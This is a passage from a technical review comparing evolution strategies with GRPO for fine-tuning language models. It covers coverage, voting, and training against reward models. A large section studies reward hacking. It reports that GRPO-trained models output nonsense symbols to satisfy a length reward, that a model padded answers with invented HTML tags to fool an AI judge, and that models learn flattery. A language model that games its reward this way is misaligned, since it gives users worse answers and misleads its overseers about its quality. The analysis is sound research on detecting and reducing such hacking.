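Ba and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both methods by splitting the same number of updates between them. On the mathematics tests, ES followed by GRPO reached 52.3% on pass@1, close to GRPO's best score, and 79.2% on pass@32, slightly above ES alone. But the combination is not reliable. When they trained Llama on GSM8K in the same order, pass@32 was 76.5%, lower than with either method alone.

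A higher pass@k also doesn't show that a model can solve a problem in more ways. As Rath and colleagues point out, pass@k depends only on how often the model is right. Their GRPO models had the same pass@32 on GSM8K as models fine-tuned on their own correct answers, but the GRPO models' correct solutions were about 15% less varied in wording. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares diversity more directly. It takes eight correct solutions from each model for the same problem and groups them by mathematical strategy. The same test on ES and GRPO models would show whether ES preserves different solution methods.

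### Choosing an answer without a verifier

Coverage is most useful when a program can pick out the correct answer, as with code that has to pass tests. Without such a program, a common approach is to take the most common answer among the samples. A correct answer with a 10% probability has a 97% chance of appearing at least once in 32 samples, but it usually won't be the most common if one wrong answer has a 40% probability.

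*Beyond the Best Guess* reports that ES models also overtook policy-gradient models in voting as the number of answers grew. On two of the three mathematics tests, the policy-gradient models did worse in voting than the models they started from. One reason may be that policy-gradient models often repeat the same wrong answers. On more than a quarter of the problems that Oat-Zero lost, nearly all its samples gave the same few answers, so more sampling would hardly help. The ES models' wrong answers were more varied, which makes it easier for a correct answer to win the vote.

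Ba and colleagues found smaller and less consistent gains. With 32 votes, ES beat GRPO by 0.2 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 1.0 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.5 on the mathematics tests. It trailed by 0.6 points on Llama-3.2-3B, where its pass@32 lead was largest. ES's samples included correct answers to more problems, but voting often failed to select them.

The lack of a verifier also affects training. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) describes a method that samples one answer from each perturbed model and sets the rewards by majority vote. It uses weight noise to get varied answers but updates the model with a gradient method instead of ES. Because the reward measures agreement, a popular wrong answer earns more than a rare correct one.

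## Rewarding short answers: a test of reward hacking

Many rewards, including those based on majority vote, can rise while the answers get worse. Qiu and colleagues claim that ES is less likely than GRPO to exploit this flaw. Their evidence is an experiment in which the reward depended only on the length of the model's answers.

### The experiment

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two prompts. One asks for 3 + 5, and the other asks whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. The researchers supplied "8" and "No" as the shortest correct answers. "Yes" follows logically from the second prompt's premises, but the reward depends only on length. It is minus the difference in length, in characters, between the model's answer and the shortest correct one. For the published results, the researchers rescaled the reward so that −2000 becomes 0 and a perfect score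 becomes 1, so each character of difference lowers the score by 0.0005.

"8" earns a perfect reward on the first prompt, but so do "7" and "#". On the second prompt, any two symbols do as well as "No". Nonsense therefore can't earn more than a short correct answer. The experiment tests which of these equally rewarded behaviours each method produces.

GRPO sampled 30 answers per prompt and was tested at eleven strengths of KL penalty, with β from 0 to 1. ES used 30 perturbed models and no KL penalty, and was tested at three noise scales. The researchers ran each setting four times, with 1,000 iterations per run. They then tested the models on eight other questions, such as the capital of France and 15% of 200, sampling 20 answers to each and measuring the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model.

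The table shows the settings whose average reward exceeded 0.85, with standard deviations over runs after the ± signs.

| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Nonsense answers in some runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | no |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | no |
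| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | no |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | no |

The best ES and GRPO settings earned nearly the same reward, with a gap of 0.008, or 16 characters, well within the variation between runs. ES changed the model's outputs about half as much, but with four runs per setting this difference is only 1.9 times its standard error. The difference is clearer for the ES setting with less noise, whose KL divergence was less than a fifth of that of the best GRPO setting, though its answers were 44 characters longer.

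Neither method made the model reliably give short answers. A reward of 0.919 means answers missed the ideal length by 162 characters on average. Most ES answers scored close to 1, so a minority of long ones probably accounts for much of that average.

With a penalty of 0 or 0.01, some GRPO runs produced short strings of nonsensical symbols instead of words. Stronger penalties prevented this. Qiu and colleagues saw no such answers from ES, although nothing in its reward discouraged them. But a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, mentions "a couple of examples" from ES too (*replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies*). The post may refer to an earlier version of the paper.

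### What the averages leave out

Qiu and colleagues excluded from their averages the runs that hacked the reward, and they don't report how many there were. The first two rows of the table could therefore each describe three runs or only two. They say only that GRPO failed "sometimes", but the failure rate is the main quantity of interest in a test of reward hacking.

The exclusions probably make GRPO look better. Suppose the starting model gives "Paris" a 5% chance of being the first token and training raises it to 95%. The token's KL divergence is then about 2.0 by the researchers' estimate. If training instead raises a nonsense symbol from one in a million to 95%, the figure is about 12.8. Including runs full of such symbols would have raised GRPO's average considerably. Leaving them out may also explain why KL divergence in the table rises as the penalty against it gets stronger, from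 0.861 with no penalty to 1.591 at β = 0.0167. Chance could also explain the rise.

The reward cut-off has a similar problem. The researchers spaced ten penalties evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1, so one must have been about 0.028. The table includes the penalties on either side of it but omits this one, apparently because its average reward was too low. There is no obvious reason for it to do worse than both a weaker and a stronger penalty, so luck probably helped decide which settings qualified. GRPO also had eleven chances to produce a good setting, while ES had three, which again favours GRPO.

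GRPO's learning rate may have limited its performance, however. At 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁶, the model's rewards stayed close to those of the starting model. Most answers became short only at 5 × 10⁻⁶, the highest rate tried. The experiment did not test a higher rate combined with a stronger penalty, which might have given a better trade-off.

The paper's biggest omission is that it doesn't measure accuracy. All eight test questions have short, known answers, but the paper uses KL divergence as a stand-in for whether the model can still answer them. This is a poor substitute because a model has to change its output probabilities to become concise, so some of the divergence is intended. The reward can also miss wrong answers. In the "Paris" example, "Lyon" is only one character shorter and would lose almost no reward. A table of correct, wrong and nonsensical answers for every run would have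 been more informative than the averages.

### Differences between runs

Qiu and colleagues report that GRPO's standard deviation was 15.5 times that of ES. This figure is the largest GRPO value in the table, 0.062, divided by the smallest ES value, 0.004. Between the settings with the highest rewards, the ratio of standard deviations is nearly 5 for reward and nearly 4 for KL divergence. With only four runs on each side, the ratio has to reach about 4 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. ES was therefore probably steadier on this task, but it is uncertain by how much.

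Results from Hoy and colleagues give this some support. After the first stage of training, their ES runs were steadier than their GRPO runs, except on Countdown at the end of the sequence.

Older work shows that ES results can also vary greatly between runs. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks with 1.7 million weights to play Atari games, running ES three times per game. On Q*bert, the three networks averaged 5,137, 16,673 and 263,242 points. Those runs started from random weights, whereas post-training runs all start from the same capable model, which probably makes their results more alike.

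### Why ES might avoid exploits

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations for why ES produced no nonsense. The better-known one is that ES maximises the average reward of a neighbourhood of models. If an exploit works only at very precise weights, most of the nearby perturbed models will lose the exploit and score badly, so ES should move elsewhere.

The idea comes from *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which illustrated it with a search over two parameters. The reward surface was shaped like a hill with its peak cut out, with the highest reward on the rim of the hole and zero reward inside it. With σ = 0.002, ES settled at the rim, as ordinary gradient ascent did. With σ = 0.16, it settled in the middle of the hole, because most of the perturbed points then landed on the high ground around it. The central point itself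 had no reward, which matters in practice because developers deploy the central model and not the perturbed ones.

They also tested robustness on a simulated humanoid robot controlled by a network of 167,000 weights. They took ten networks trained by ES, ten by a policy-gradient method called TRPO and ten by a genetic algorithm, all of which made the robot walk about equally well. They added random noise with σ = 0.02 to the weights, 1,000 times per network. The ES networks kept significantly more of their original performance than the others.

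For small noise, the average loss from curvature is proportional to the square of the noise scale σ, so halving σ cuts the penalty on sharp peaks to a quarter. Lehman and colleagues accept that ES follows the slope when the noise is small enough. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020), a reply to their work, argues that ES and finite differences converge anyway as the population grows. But its proof assumes that both methods use perturbations of the same size, so it doesn't show that large noise behaves like small noise.

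The language model's perturbations have a total length of about 84, compared with about 8 for the robot's network. They are longer despite a smaller σ (0.001 rather than 0.02) because the language model has so many more weights. Dailey and colleagues found that, partway through training, noise of this size made nearly all the perturbed models worse than the current one. The noise is therefore large enough to affect the reward, and the neighbourhood argument could apply to language models.

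The argument fits the conciseness experiment badly, though, because it requires nonsense to be fragile under noise, and this reward makes nonsense quite robust. If noise turns a model that writes "#" into one that writes "%", the reward stays the same. Only noise that brings back long answers would lower it, and that would hurt a model with correct short answers just as much. One could check this by adding ES-sized noise to the GRPO models that produced nonsense. If they still produced short strings, neighbourhood averaging could not explain why ES avoided nonsense. Qiu and colleagues do not report this check.

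Their other explanation seems more plausible to me. GRPO samples every token, so it has many chances to produce a symbol that earns a high reward. Suppose a nonsense symbol has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the first token. If each iteration uses both prompts, a GRPO run scores 60,000 answers, and about 60 of them would start with the symbol even if its probability never rose. Each short one would get a higher reward than the long answers sampled alongside it, so GRPO would make it more likely. An ES run scores just as many answers but decodes greedily, so the symbol appears only if noise makes it the most probable token.

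If this is right, ES's protection against reward hacking comes largely from greedy decoding, and training on sampled answers would weaken it. Repeating the conciseness experiment with sampled answers would show by how much.

### Exploits that survive averaging

Averaging can also favour an exploit. Suppose ordinary good answers earn 0.9 throughout a neighbourhood, while an exploit earns 1 but any perturbed model that loses it earns only 0.5. ES then favours the exploit if more than 80% of the perturbed models keep it. If 90% keep it, the average reward is 0.95, but if only half do, the average falls to 0.75, below the 0.9 from ordinary answers.

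An exploit with a very high reward can raise the average reward even if few perturbed models keep it. For example, if the exploit gets a reward of 100 and ordinary behaviour gets 1, the average rises even when only 2% of the perturbed models keep the exploit.

The Q*bert run that averaged 263,242 points is an example of this. Its network found a bug in which, after it completed the first level and jumped between platforms in a seemingly random way, the platforms started to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million. This worked in only 8 of 30 test games, but the average was still about 16 times that of the next-best run. In another solution, the network repeatedly jumped off the platform to lure an enemy after it, because killing the enemy earned enough points to regain the lost life. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used a version of ES that moves to a weighted average of the 50 best of 798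 perturbed networks, so it discards low scores instead of letting them count against an exploit. But the plain z-score version has no protection against a huge outlier either. The conciseness experiment couldn't reveal this weakness because no exploit could score higher than a correct answer.

Other kinds of evolutionary search have long found such loopholes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes an attempt to evolve a controller to brake landing aircraft. Evolution produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once by exploiting a flaw in how the simulator calculated the force on the braking cable.

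The exploits that matter most in preference training are general habits that don't depend on a single token or a precise set of weights. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists padding, agreeing with the user and fabricated reasoning among the strategies that raise a learned reward without improving the answers. A model that has learned to flatter will probably still flatter after a small random change to its weights. If the reward model rewards flattery, models with similar weights will also score well, and averaging over them won't steer training away from it.

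Greedy decoding doesn't help much here either, because many starting models already pad and flatter. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates the problem in an exact toy model with five possible outputs. It compares a flexible search, which can shift probability to any output, with a search limited to a bounded family of changes. When the flawed reward overvalued outputs that were rare at the start, the flexible search first raised the true reward from 0.31 to 0.67 and then lowered it to 0.40. The limited search ended at 0.60. When the flaw instead favoured an output that was already common, the limited search failed too, with a true reward of 0.04 and a measured reward of 0.87. The toy model doesn't include ES, but it suggests that a method which rarely reaches unusual outputs is protected only against exploits that depend on them.

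#### Evidence from gradient training

The best evidence that flat regions can reduce reward hacking comes from a gradient method. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) added a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, which steers training towards regions where the reward changes slowly. They argue that a big jump in measured reward after a small change in an answer is usually an error, since true quality rarely changes so abruptly. Their proof assumes that actions vary continuously, but text is discrete.

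In one experiment, Qwen2.5 models were trained on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO. A small language model, given the correct answer, scored each response from 1 to 5. Without any safeguard, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned to get undeserved high scores by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags.

Accuracy on GSM8K after training against the judge, in %:

| Safeguard | 0.5 billion weights | 1.5 billion weights |
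|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| None | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0 | 67.8 |

These results make the neighbourhood argument more credible for exploits that depend on odd formatting. They also show that GRPO can get this kind of protection without giving up backpropagation, so comparing ES only with unprotected GRPO isn't enough to make a case for ES.

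But ES and the gradient penalty favour flatness in different ways, so a result for one may not carry over to the other. The gradient penalty acts on the slope at the current weights, while ES responds to the average drop in reward over a fixed distance. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that some flawed rewards could have peaks that are flat but wrong, in which case seeking flatness could cause reward hacking. They did not see this in their experiments, but a reward model that scores padded answers higher seems a natural place to look for it.

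### A better test

No published study appears to have trained models with both ES and GRPO on a reward with a known exploit and continued until most outputs used the exploit. Experiments that use ES to train against reward models are closer to such a test than the conciseness task is, but a direct test needs a second, more trustworthy score that neither method trains on.

Ackermann and colleagues describe a suitable set-up for GRPO. They used a large reward model to pick the better summary in each pair, then trained a second reward model on those choices. GRPO maximised the second model's score, the proxy, and the researchers checked the resulting summaries with the large model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They plotted this trusted score against the KL divergence from the starting model. The curve rises while the language model is improving and turns down once it learns to exploit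 the proxy, even though the proxy score is still going up.

A comparison could run ES and GRPO with the same starting model, prompts and proxy, and measure the trusted score at regular checkpoints. Both would need to train long enough to reach the same high proxy scores, since a method that optimises the proxy poorly will also hack it less. The conciseness experiment met this condition because ES matched GRPO's reward.

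KL divergence alone would not be a fair scale for the comparison, because random drift can change an ES model's outputs in ways unrelated to the reward, as the measurements on other tasks showed. Also plotting the trusted score against the proxy score would show how much real quality each method gains for the same increase in proxy score.

The choice of proxy matters too. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) introduced different errors into a reward and found that mistakes among the highest-scoring answers do the most damage. Performance could look acceptable at a small KL divergence and then collapse as the divergence grew. The test could therefore use one proxy that gives a large bonus for a rare string of symbols and another that gives a moderate bonus for padding or flattery. If the neighbourhood argument is right, ES should resist a fragile exploit like the rare string better than GRPO does, and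 more noise should strengthen that resistance, but ES should have no such advantage on padding.

Further runs could separate the possible causes. ES with sampled answers would isolate the effect of greedy decoding, and GRPO with a gradient penalty would show whether ES has any advantage over a flatness-seeking gradient method. Every setting would need several seeds, and the results should include all runs and the number that were hacked. People should also read some of the answers, because the trusted reward model could also reward padding.

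## Training against a reward model of human preferences

Few researchers have used ES to train a language model against a learned reward model. Korotyshova and colleagues did so in two experiments with ESSA, the method used in the speed test on 128 GPUs.

### Reducing the search to a few thousand numbers

ESSA first trains two LoRA matrices, A and B, for each attention matrix in the model with supervised fine-tuning. At rank 8, A reduces the layer's input from several thousand numbers to 8, and B turns those 8 into a change in the layer's output.

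Singular value decomposition then describes each small matrix as a set of perpendicular input directions, an output direction for each, and a strength for each pair, called a singular value. For example, a matrix that stretches the first coordinate by 3 and halves the second has singular values of 3 and 0.5. ESSA freezes the directions and changes only the singular values, so it could change the 3 to 2.5 but could not make the matrix respond to a new direction.

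Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with four attention matrices each. ESSA tunes 8 singular values in each of the two LoRA matrices per attention matrix, so it searches over 28 × 4 × 2 × 8 = 1,792 numbers. ESSA's search can strengthen, weaken or reverse what fine-tuning taught the model, but it can't add anything in a new direction.

There is some evidence that singular values are useful controls. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that scaling down the singular values of certain directions that LoRA training had introduced helped models recover their ability to predict pretraining text, with little drop in performance on the new task.

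### How CMA-ES searches

ESSA adjusts the singular values with CMA-ES, the form of ES that also learns the shape of its noise. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, describes its search distribution with a centre m, an overall step size σ and a covariance matrix C, which sets the shape. Each round samples a population of settings,

x = m + σ · (random noise with covariance C),

ranks them by reward, and moves the centre to a weighted average of the best ones, typically about half. Only the ranking matters, so a setting with an absurdly high reward has no more influence than one that barely came first.

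The covariance matrix then shifts towards the steps that succeeded. *EvoGrad* (2025) gives an update of the form

C ← (1 − c₁ − c₂) · C + c₁ · ppᵀ + c₂ · Σ wᵢyᵢyᵢᵀ,

where yᵢ is the i-th best step from the old centre divided by σ, wᵢ is its weight, p is a running record of the centre's recent moves, and c₁ and c₂ are learning rates. Suppose that there are two parameters and the best step was (1, 1). Every entry of yyᵀ is then 1, including the entries that link the two parameters, so later noise is more likely to raise or lower them together. The step size σ grows when the centre keeps moving the same way and shrinks when successive moves cancel out.

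CMA-ES needs a small search space because its covariance matrix C has n(n + 1)/2 separate entries for n parameters. That is 1.6 million entries for 1,792 parameters, which is manageable, but more than 2 × 10¹⁹ for all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model.

Even a few thousand parameters are probably too many for ESSA to learn much about the shape of the noise. Its main GSM8K run had 3,584 parameters, which gives C 6.4 million distinct entries, but made only about 50 updates. The usual learning rates for C shrink with the square of the number of parameters. If ESSA used them, C changed by less than 0.1% over the whole run, and the noise stayed almost equal in every direction. In practice, ESSA may be little more than plain ES in a small space, with a rule for adjusting the step size.

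### The two preference experiments

In the first experiment, Korotyshova and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, a collection of prompts with answers that people rated for helpfulness and other qualities. The rewards came from ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the model on 19,000 examples, then trained it on 1,300 others for up to four hours, using either ESSA or LoRA-GRPO.

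ArmoRM reward on validation prompts:

| LoRA rank | Starting model | ESSA | LoRA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.815 | 2.909 | 3.130 |
| 16 | 1.815 | 2.913 | 3.220 |
| 32 | 1.815 | 2.874 | 3.089 |

LoRA-GRPO scored higher than ESSA at every rank, and its gain over the starting model was 20% to 28% larger. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that ESSA matches or exceeds LoRA-GRPO in all the reported LoRA comparisons. The paper doesn't report the spread over seeds for these rewards, but at each rank the gap between the methods is larger than the differences between ranks for either method.

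The experiment used ArmoRM's scores both to train the models and to evaluate them on new validation prompts, so the table shows only that GRPO was better at raising those scores. People might prefer the GRPO model's answers, or GRPO might have exploited more of ArmoRM's mistakes. The experiment had no second judge with which to distinguish between these explanations.

Some other measurements at rank 16 give a rough idea of how the answers changed:

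| Measurement | Starting model | ESSA | LoRA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 626 | 745 | 722 |
| Share of word pairs that are distinct | 0.201 | 0.613 | 0.733 |
| Entropy of the output | 0.642 | 0.735 | 1.973 |
| Change in the LoRA update, relative to its original size | 0 | 2.4 | 4.2 |

Answers grew by 19% with ESSA and 15% with GRPO, so longer answers do not explain GRPO's higher reward. The starting model seems to have repeated itself often, and both methods may have gained much of their reward by fixing this. GRPO also tripled the entropy, whereas entropy often collapses when GRPO is used to train models on mathematics. Someone would have to read the answers to tell whether the higher entropy reflects richer answers or less coherent ones.

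ESSA changed the weights less than GRPO did, whereas in full-parameter training evolution strategies changed them more. The random-walk law predicts less drift when the search covers fewer parameters. The preference experiments did not test whether ESSA also caused less forgetting.

The second experiment used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices between pairs of assistant replies, which covers helpfulness and safety. It trained Mistral-7B using rewards from a much smaller model based on DeBERTa. This time ESSA overtook LoRA-GRPO within the first hour and finished with a higher reward.

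Korotyshova and colleagues then used GPT-4o, which was not used in the training, to compare the two models' answers to held-out prompts. ESSA and GRPO each won 12% of the comparisons, and the other 76% were ties. ESSA's higher reward therefore gave it no visible advantage in this comparison.

This is the better of the two tests, but the paper does not give the number of prompts. If there were 200, each method won 24 comparisons, and ESSA's true share of the decided cases could be between about 36% and 64%. The paper also does not compare either method with the starting model, so a tie could mean that both improved the answers equally or that neither changed them much. No people judged the answers in either experiment, and GPT-4o's preferences may differ from people's.

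### Why the choice of baseline decides the verdict

The same paper includes tasks where a program checks the answers, so doubts about the judge don't apply to them. The next table shows average test accuracy (%) over five seeds for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-8B on IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions. The online DPO baseline trains on preference pairs built from the model's own newly generated answers.

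| Method | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 72.3 | 45.1 |
| LoRA-GRPO | 82.3 | 48.3 |
| PPO with LoRA | 79.1 | 55.9 |
| Online DPO with LoRA | 81.8 | 55.9 |
| ESSA | 86.7 | 55.5 |
| Full-parameter GRPO, without the fine-tuning stage | 87.0 | 69.2 |

On IFEval, ESSA scores 7.2 points above LoRA-GRPO, level with PPO, and 13.7 points below full-parameter GRPO. Whether this result favors gradient-free training over policy gradients therefore depends on the baseline.

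LoRA-GRPO did much worse than PPO and ESSA on IFEval. PPO started from the same fine-tuned model and also trained LoRA matrices with gradients, but it matched ESSA using 51,200 scored answers to ESSA's 1,764,000. LoRA and backpropagation therefore can't explain LoRA-GRPO's poor result. The learning rate probably doesn't explain it either, since 48.3% was the best score across the nine rates tried. Something else in the GRPO set-up must have caused the low score.

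On GSM8K, ESSA's lead over LoRA-GRPO also varied with the LoRA rank. It was 4.4 points at rank 16 but only 0.6 in a separate comparison at rank 8. LoRA-GRPO did worse at rank 16 than at rank 8, although a rank-16 matrix can represent anything a rank-8 matrix can.

Full-parameter GRPO is also hard to compare with the other methods because it skipped the fine-tuning stage, which may have lowered accuracy in some cases. When Korotyshova and colleagues varied the amount of fine-tuning data for mathematics, the starting model scored highest on MATH500 with the least data. It scored 50.1% with 5% of the data and 45.8% with all of it. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B solved 90.5% of GSM8K before any training, more than any model in the table, though they probably used a different version of the model. Some of the gains from ESSA and the LoRA baselines may therefore come from recovering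 abilities lost in fine-tuning rather than learning new ones.

The position of the LoRA matrices could also matter. ESSA adds them only to the attention layers. The LoRA baselines probably do the same, since they start from the same fine-tuned model. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, but that attention-only LoRA does worse than LoRA on all layers, even with the same number of trained parameters. A stronger LoRA baseline would include the other layers.

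Both preference experiments ran LoRA-GRPO at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which may have been too low. According to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, LoRA typically needs about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning. On GSM8K, the best rate for LoRA-GRPO was 10⁻⁴, ten times the rate used for full-parameter GRPO. At rank 16, LoRA-GRPO's accuracy was 82.3% at 10⁻⁴ and 78.9% at 10⁻⁵. The paper describes a search over nine rates but publishes no search results for the two preference tasks. If the rate was too low, the experiments underestimate GRPO's lead on HelpSteer2 and overestimate ESSA's lead on HH-RLHF.

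#### Larger models and other forms of ES

On six mathematics tests with Qwen2.5-32B, ESSA averaged 44.0% on single answers and LoRA-GRPO averaged 42.5%. With eight attempts per problem, both reached 60.2%. In full-parameter training, by contrast, ES usually trails on single answers and leads with multiple attempts. With Qwen2.5-72B, ESSA led by 0.2 points on single answers and 0.6 points with eight attempts.

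The 32B comparison gives every score a standard deviation of 0.1 points over five seeds. This looks too small, because on AIME, with 30 problems and 16 answers to each, a single answer changes the score by 0.2 points. The small leads in this comparison are probably less certain than they appear.

ESSA also matched full-parameter ES on Countdown with Qwen2.5-7B, so the smaller search space did not seem to limit it there. But the full-parameter run used a learning rate of 0.0001, a fifth of the rate Qiu and colleagues used in their own Countdown runs, and might have done better at that higher rate.

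### The same numbers with a different optimiser

To separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the search space, Korotyshova and colleagues also used GRPO to train only the singular values. They started from fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B that solved about 40% to 42% of MATH500. ESSA reached 72.3% at rank 2, adjusting only 448 numbers. GRPO reached 42.2%, 32.2%, 48.8% and 51.0% at ranks 2, 4, 8 and 16, so at rank 4 it finished below its starting point. They conclude that searching with a population works much better than GRPO when only the singular values are trained.

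The result could mean that ESSA's search is especially strong, that gradients work poorly in this space, or that something was wrong with the GRPO runs. A comparison of gradient-free methods at rank 16 helps distinguish between these explanations. Each method tried 96 settings per update and scored the same total number of answers.

Test accuracy, in %:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
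| Starting model | 78.0 | 42.0 |
| CMA-ES (ESSA) | 86.7 | 70.6 |
| Plain ES | 89.3 | 73.6 |
| Augmented random search | 88.4 | 75.4 |
| Random search | 84.2 | 63.6 |
| MeZO | 82.6 | 47.2 |

Plain ES and augmented random search, a close relative that updates using the most informative mirrored pairs of perturbations, both finished ahead of CMA-ES. CMA-ES was kept because it improved fastest at first, but learning the shape of the noise, as CMA-ES does, was clearly not necessary.

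Random search gained 21.6 points on MATH500 and beat the best GRPO run by 12.6 points, though it used about 19 times as many scored answers. Such a simple method could not have done this unless good settings were fairly common near the starting model. The directions learned in fine-tuning don't seem essential. In a test on GSM8K, ESSA raised accuracy from 77.7% to 83.8% with those directions and to 82.3% with random ones.

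So ESSA does not need an especially strong search to do well here, and something else must explain GRPO's poor results. GRPO may not have moved the singular values far enough. At all four ranks, it scored highest at 10⁻², the largest learning rate tried. With an Adam-type optimiser, each update moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate, and these runs made at most about 480 updates. At any of the six lowest rates, even a singular value that moved in the same direction at every update would have changed by no more than about 0.24. By comparison, ESSA's noise had a typical size of 0.32 per singular value in the first round.

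MeZO's weak result fits this explanation, because MeZO normally measures the slope very close to the current weights. Small local steps may be a poor way to explore this space.

However, some of the GRPO runs also look broken. At rank 4, the six lowest learning rates produced an accuracy of exactly 0%, as did the three lowest at rank 2. At a rate of 10⁻⁶, no singular value should have moved by more than about 0.0005, so the model should have stayed close to its starting accuracy of 40%. In the ordinary LoRA-GRPO runs, accuracy fell to zero only at the two highest rates, where training can easily become unstable. A fault in the code or number format seems more likely to me than a real effect of gradients.

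Experiments by other groups also suggest that GRPO can work in very small search spaces. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) built their search space from the singular vectors of the model's weights and tuned the learning rate for each number of parameters. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 64.6% to 74.6% on MATH500 with 13 trained parameters and to 78.0% with 6,272. Training all the weights gave 78.2%. Their parameters mix the singular directions, while ESSA's only scale them, so the two search spaces are not equivalent.

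In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) made a better-controlled comparison in a simplified version of that space. They replaced GRPO with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores seen so far and uses it to choose the next setting to try. Both methods used the same random directions, training data and number of answers, and the search could move each parameter only about as far as GRPO could have.

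With one, two or four parameters, the gradient-free method beat GRPO by 0.3 to 1.4 points on GSM8K and MATH500, averaged over four base models. Most of the lead came from Qwen2.5-7B. This supports the idea that gradient-free search can match or perhaps slightly beat GRPO when there are very few parameters to train. A 21-point advantage for ESSA therefore looks more like a problem with the GRPO runs, though ESSA searches hundreds or thousands of parameters, so this result may not apply to it.

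### The starting model and the cost of scoring

ESSA improves a model even without the fine-tuning stage, but it ends at a lower accuracy. It does not need much fine-tuning data. On MATH500, ESSA finished between 69.9% and 72.8% whether the researchers used 5% of the fine-tuning data or all of it. Fine-tuning for another task can also help. A model fine-tuned on instructions like those in IFEval did almost as well on HelpSteer2 as one fine-tuned on HelpSteer2, but fine-tuning on HelpSteer2 transferred less well to IFEval.

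The fine-tuning takes little computing time. For HelpSteer2 at rank 16, it took 3.7 GPU-hours, compared with 32 for a four-hour run on eight GPUs. But it used almost fifteen times as many examples as the search did, which is a limitation where good example answers are scarce.

The time it takes to query the reward model may be a bigger problem. With 42 perturbed models and 100 prompts, each update takes 4,200 queries. On IFEval, where a simple program checks the answers, ESSA scored 14 times as many answers as LoRA-GRPO in four hours. On HelpSteer2, with the same language model and an 8-billion-parameter reward model, ESSA scored 144,000 answers, compared with 163,840 for LoRA-GRPO at rank 8.

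Longer answers could also have slowed ESSA down, and the paper breaks down the time in detail only for mathematics, where scoring took 0.3% of each ESSA update. But ESSA did worse than GRPO on HelpSteer2, where it had no more answers to learn from than GRPO did, and reached a higher reward than GRPO on HH-RLHF, where the reward model was much smaller. Two experiments can't establish the cause, but the pattern is what we'd expect if ES needs rewards that take little compute to make up for learning less from each answer.

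Learned rewards can also add noise to ESSA's rankings, because some prompts receive higher scores than others whatever the model writes. These differences cancel out only if all the perturbed models answer the same prompts, but the published ESSA algorithm draws a separate batch for each model. If the code does this, and prompts differ in average score with a standard deviation of 1, the choice of 100 prompts shifts a model's average reward by about 0.1. Giving every perturbed model the same batch would remove this noise without extra computation.

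### AI judges and other rewards

*Elo-Evolve* (2026) takes its reward directly from an AI judge, a language model that compares each answer with an opponent's and gives 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Despite its name, it trains the model with GRPO. ES could use the same reward, but each comparison requires a call to the judge, so the computation needed for extra answers would matter even more.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses ES to train models to judge their own knowledge. The reward depends on how well a model's answer to a question agrees with its separate statement about whether it knows the answer. A policy gradient could in principle optimise this reward by treating the two responses as one episode with a shared reward, although the paper presents the task as one that standard gradient training cannot optimise directly. The reward is calculated rather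 than predicted by a model of human preferences, so the paper does not show how ES performs when a learned reward model makes mistakes.

No published study appears to compare full-parameter ES with GRPO on a learned reward model and then ask people which answers they prefer.

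## Learning directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers

DPO trains on preferences without a reward model, but it needs backpropagation. A few groups have tried to avoid both the reward model and backpropagation by comparing perturbed models.

### What a yes-or-no answer reveals about the gradient

These methods rely on a comparison oracle, which takes two models and returns which one is better. The oracle can be a person, a panel of voters or a calculation on stored preference pairs. It gives no score, so a large improvement and a small one produce the same answer.

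If a small random change to the weights improves the model, the change lies within 90 degrees of the gradient, the direction in which the model improves fastest. Testing even one change therefore narrows down the gradient, and the algorithm can estimate it by adding up the changes that helped and subtracting the ones that hurt.

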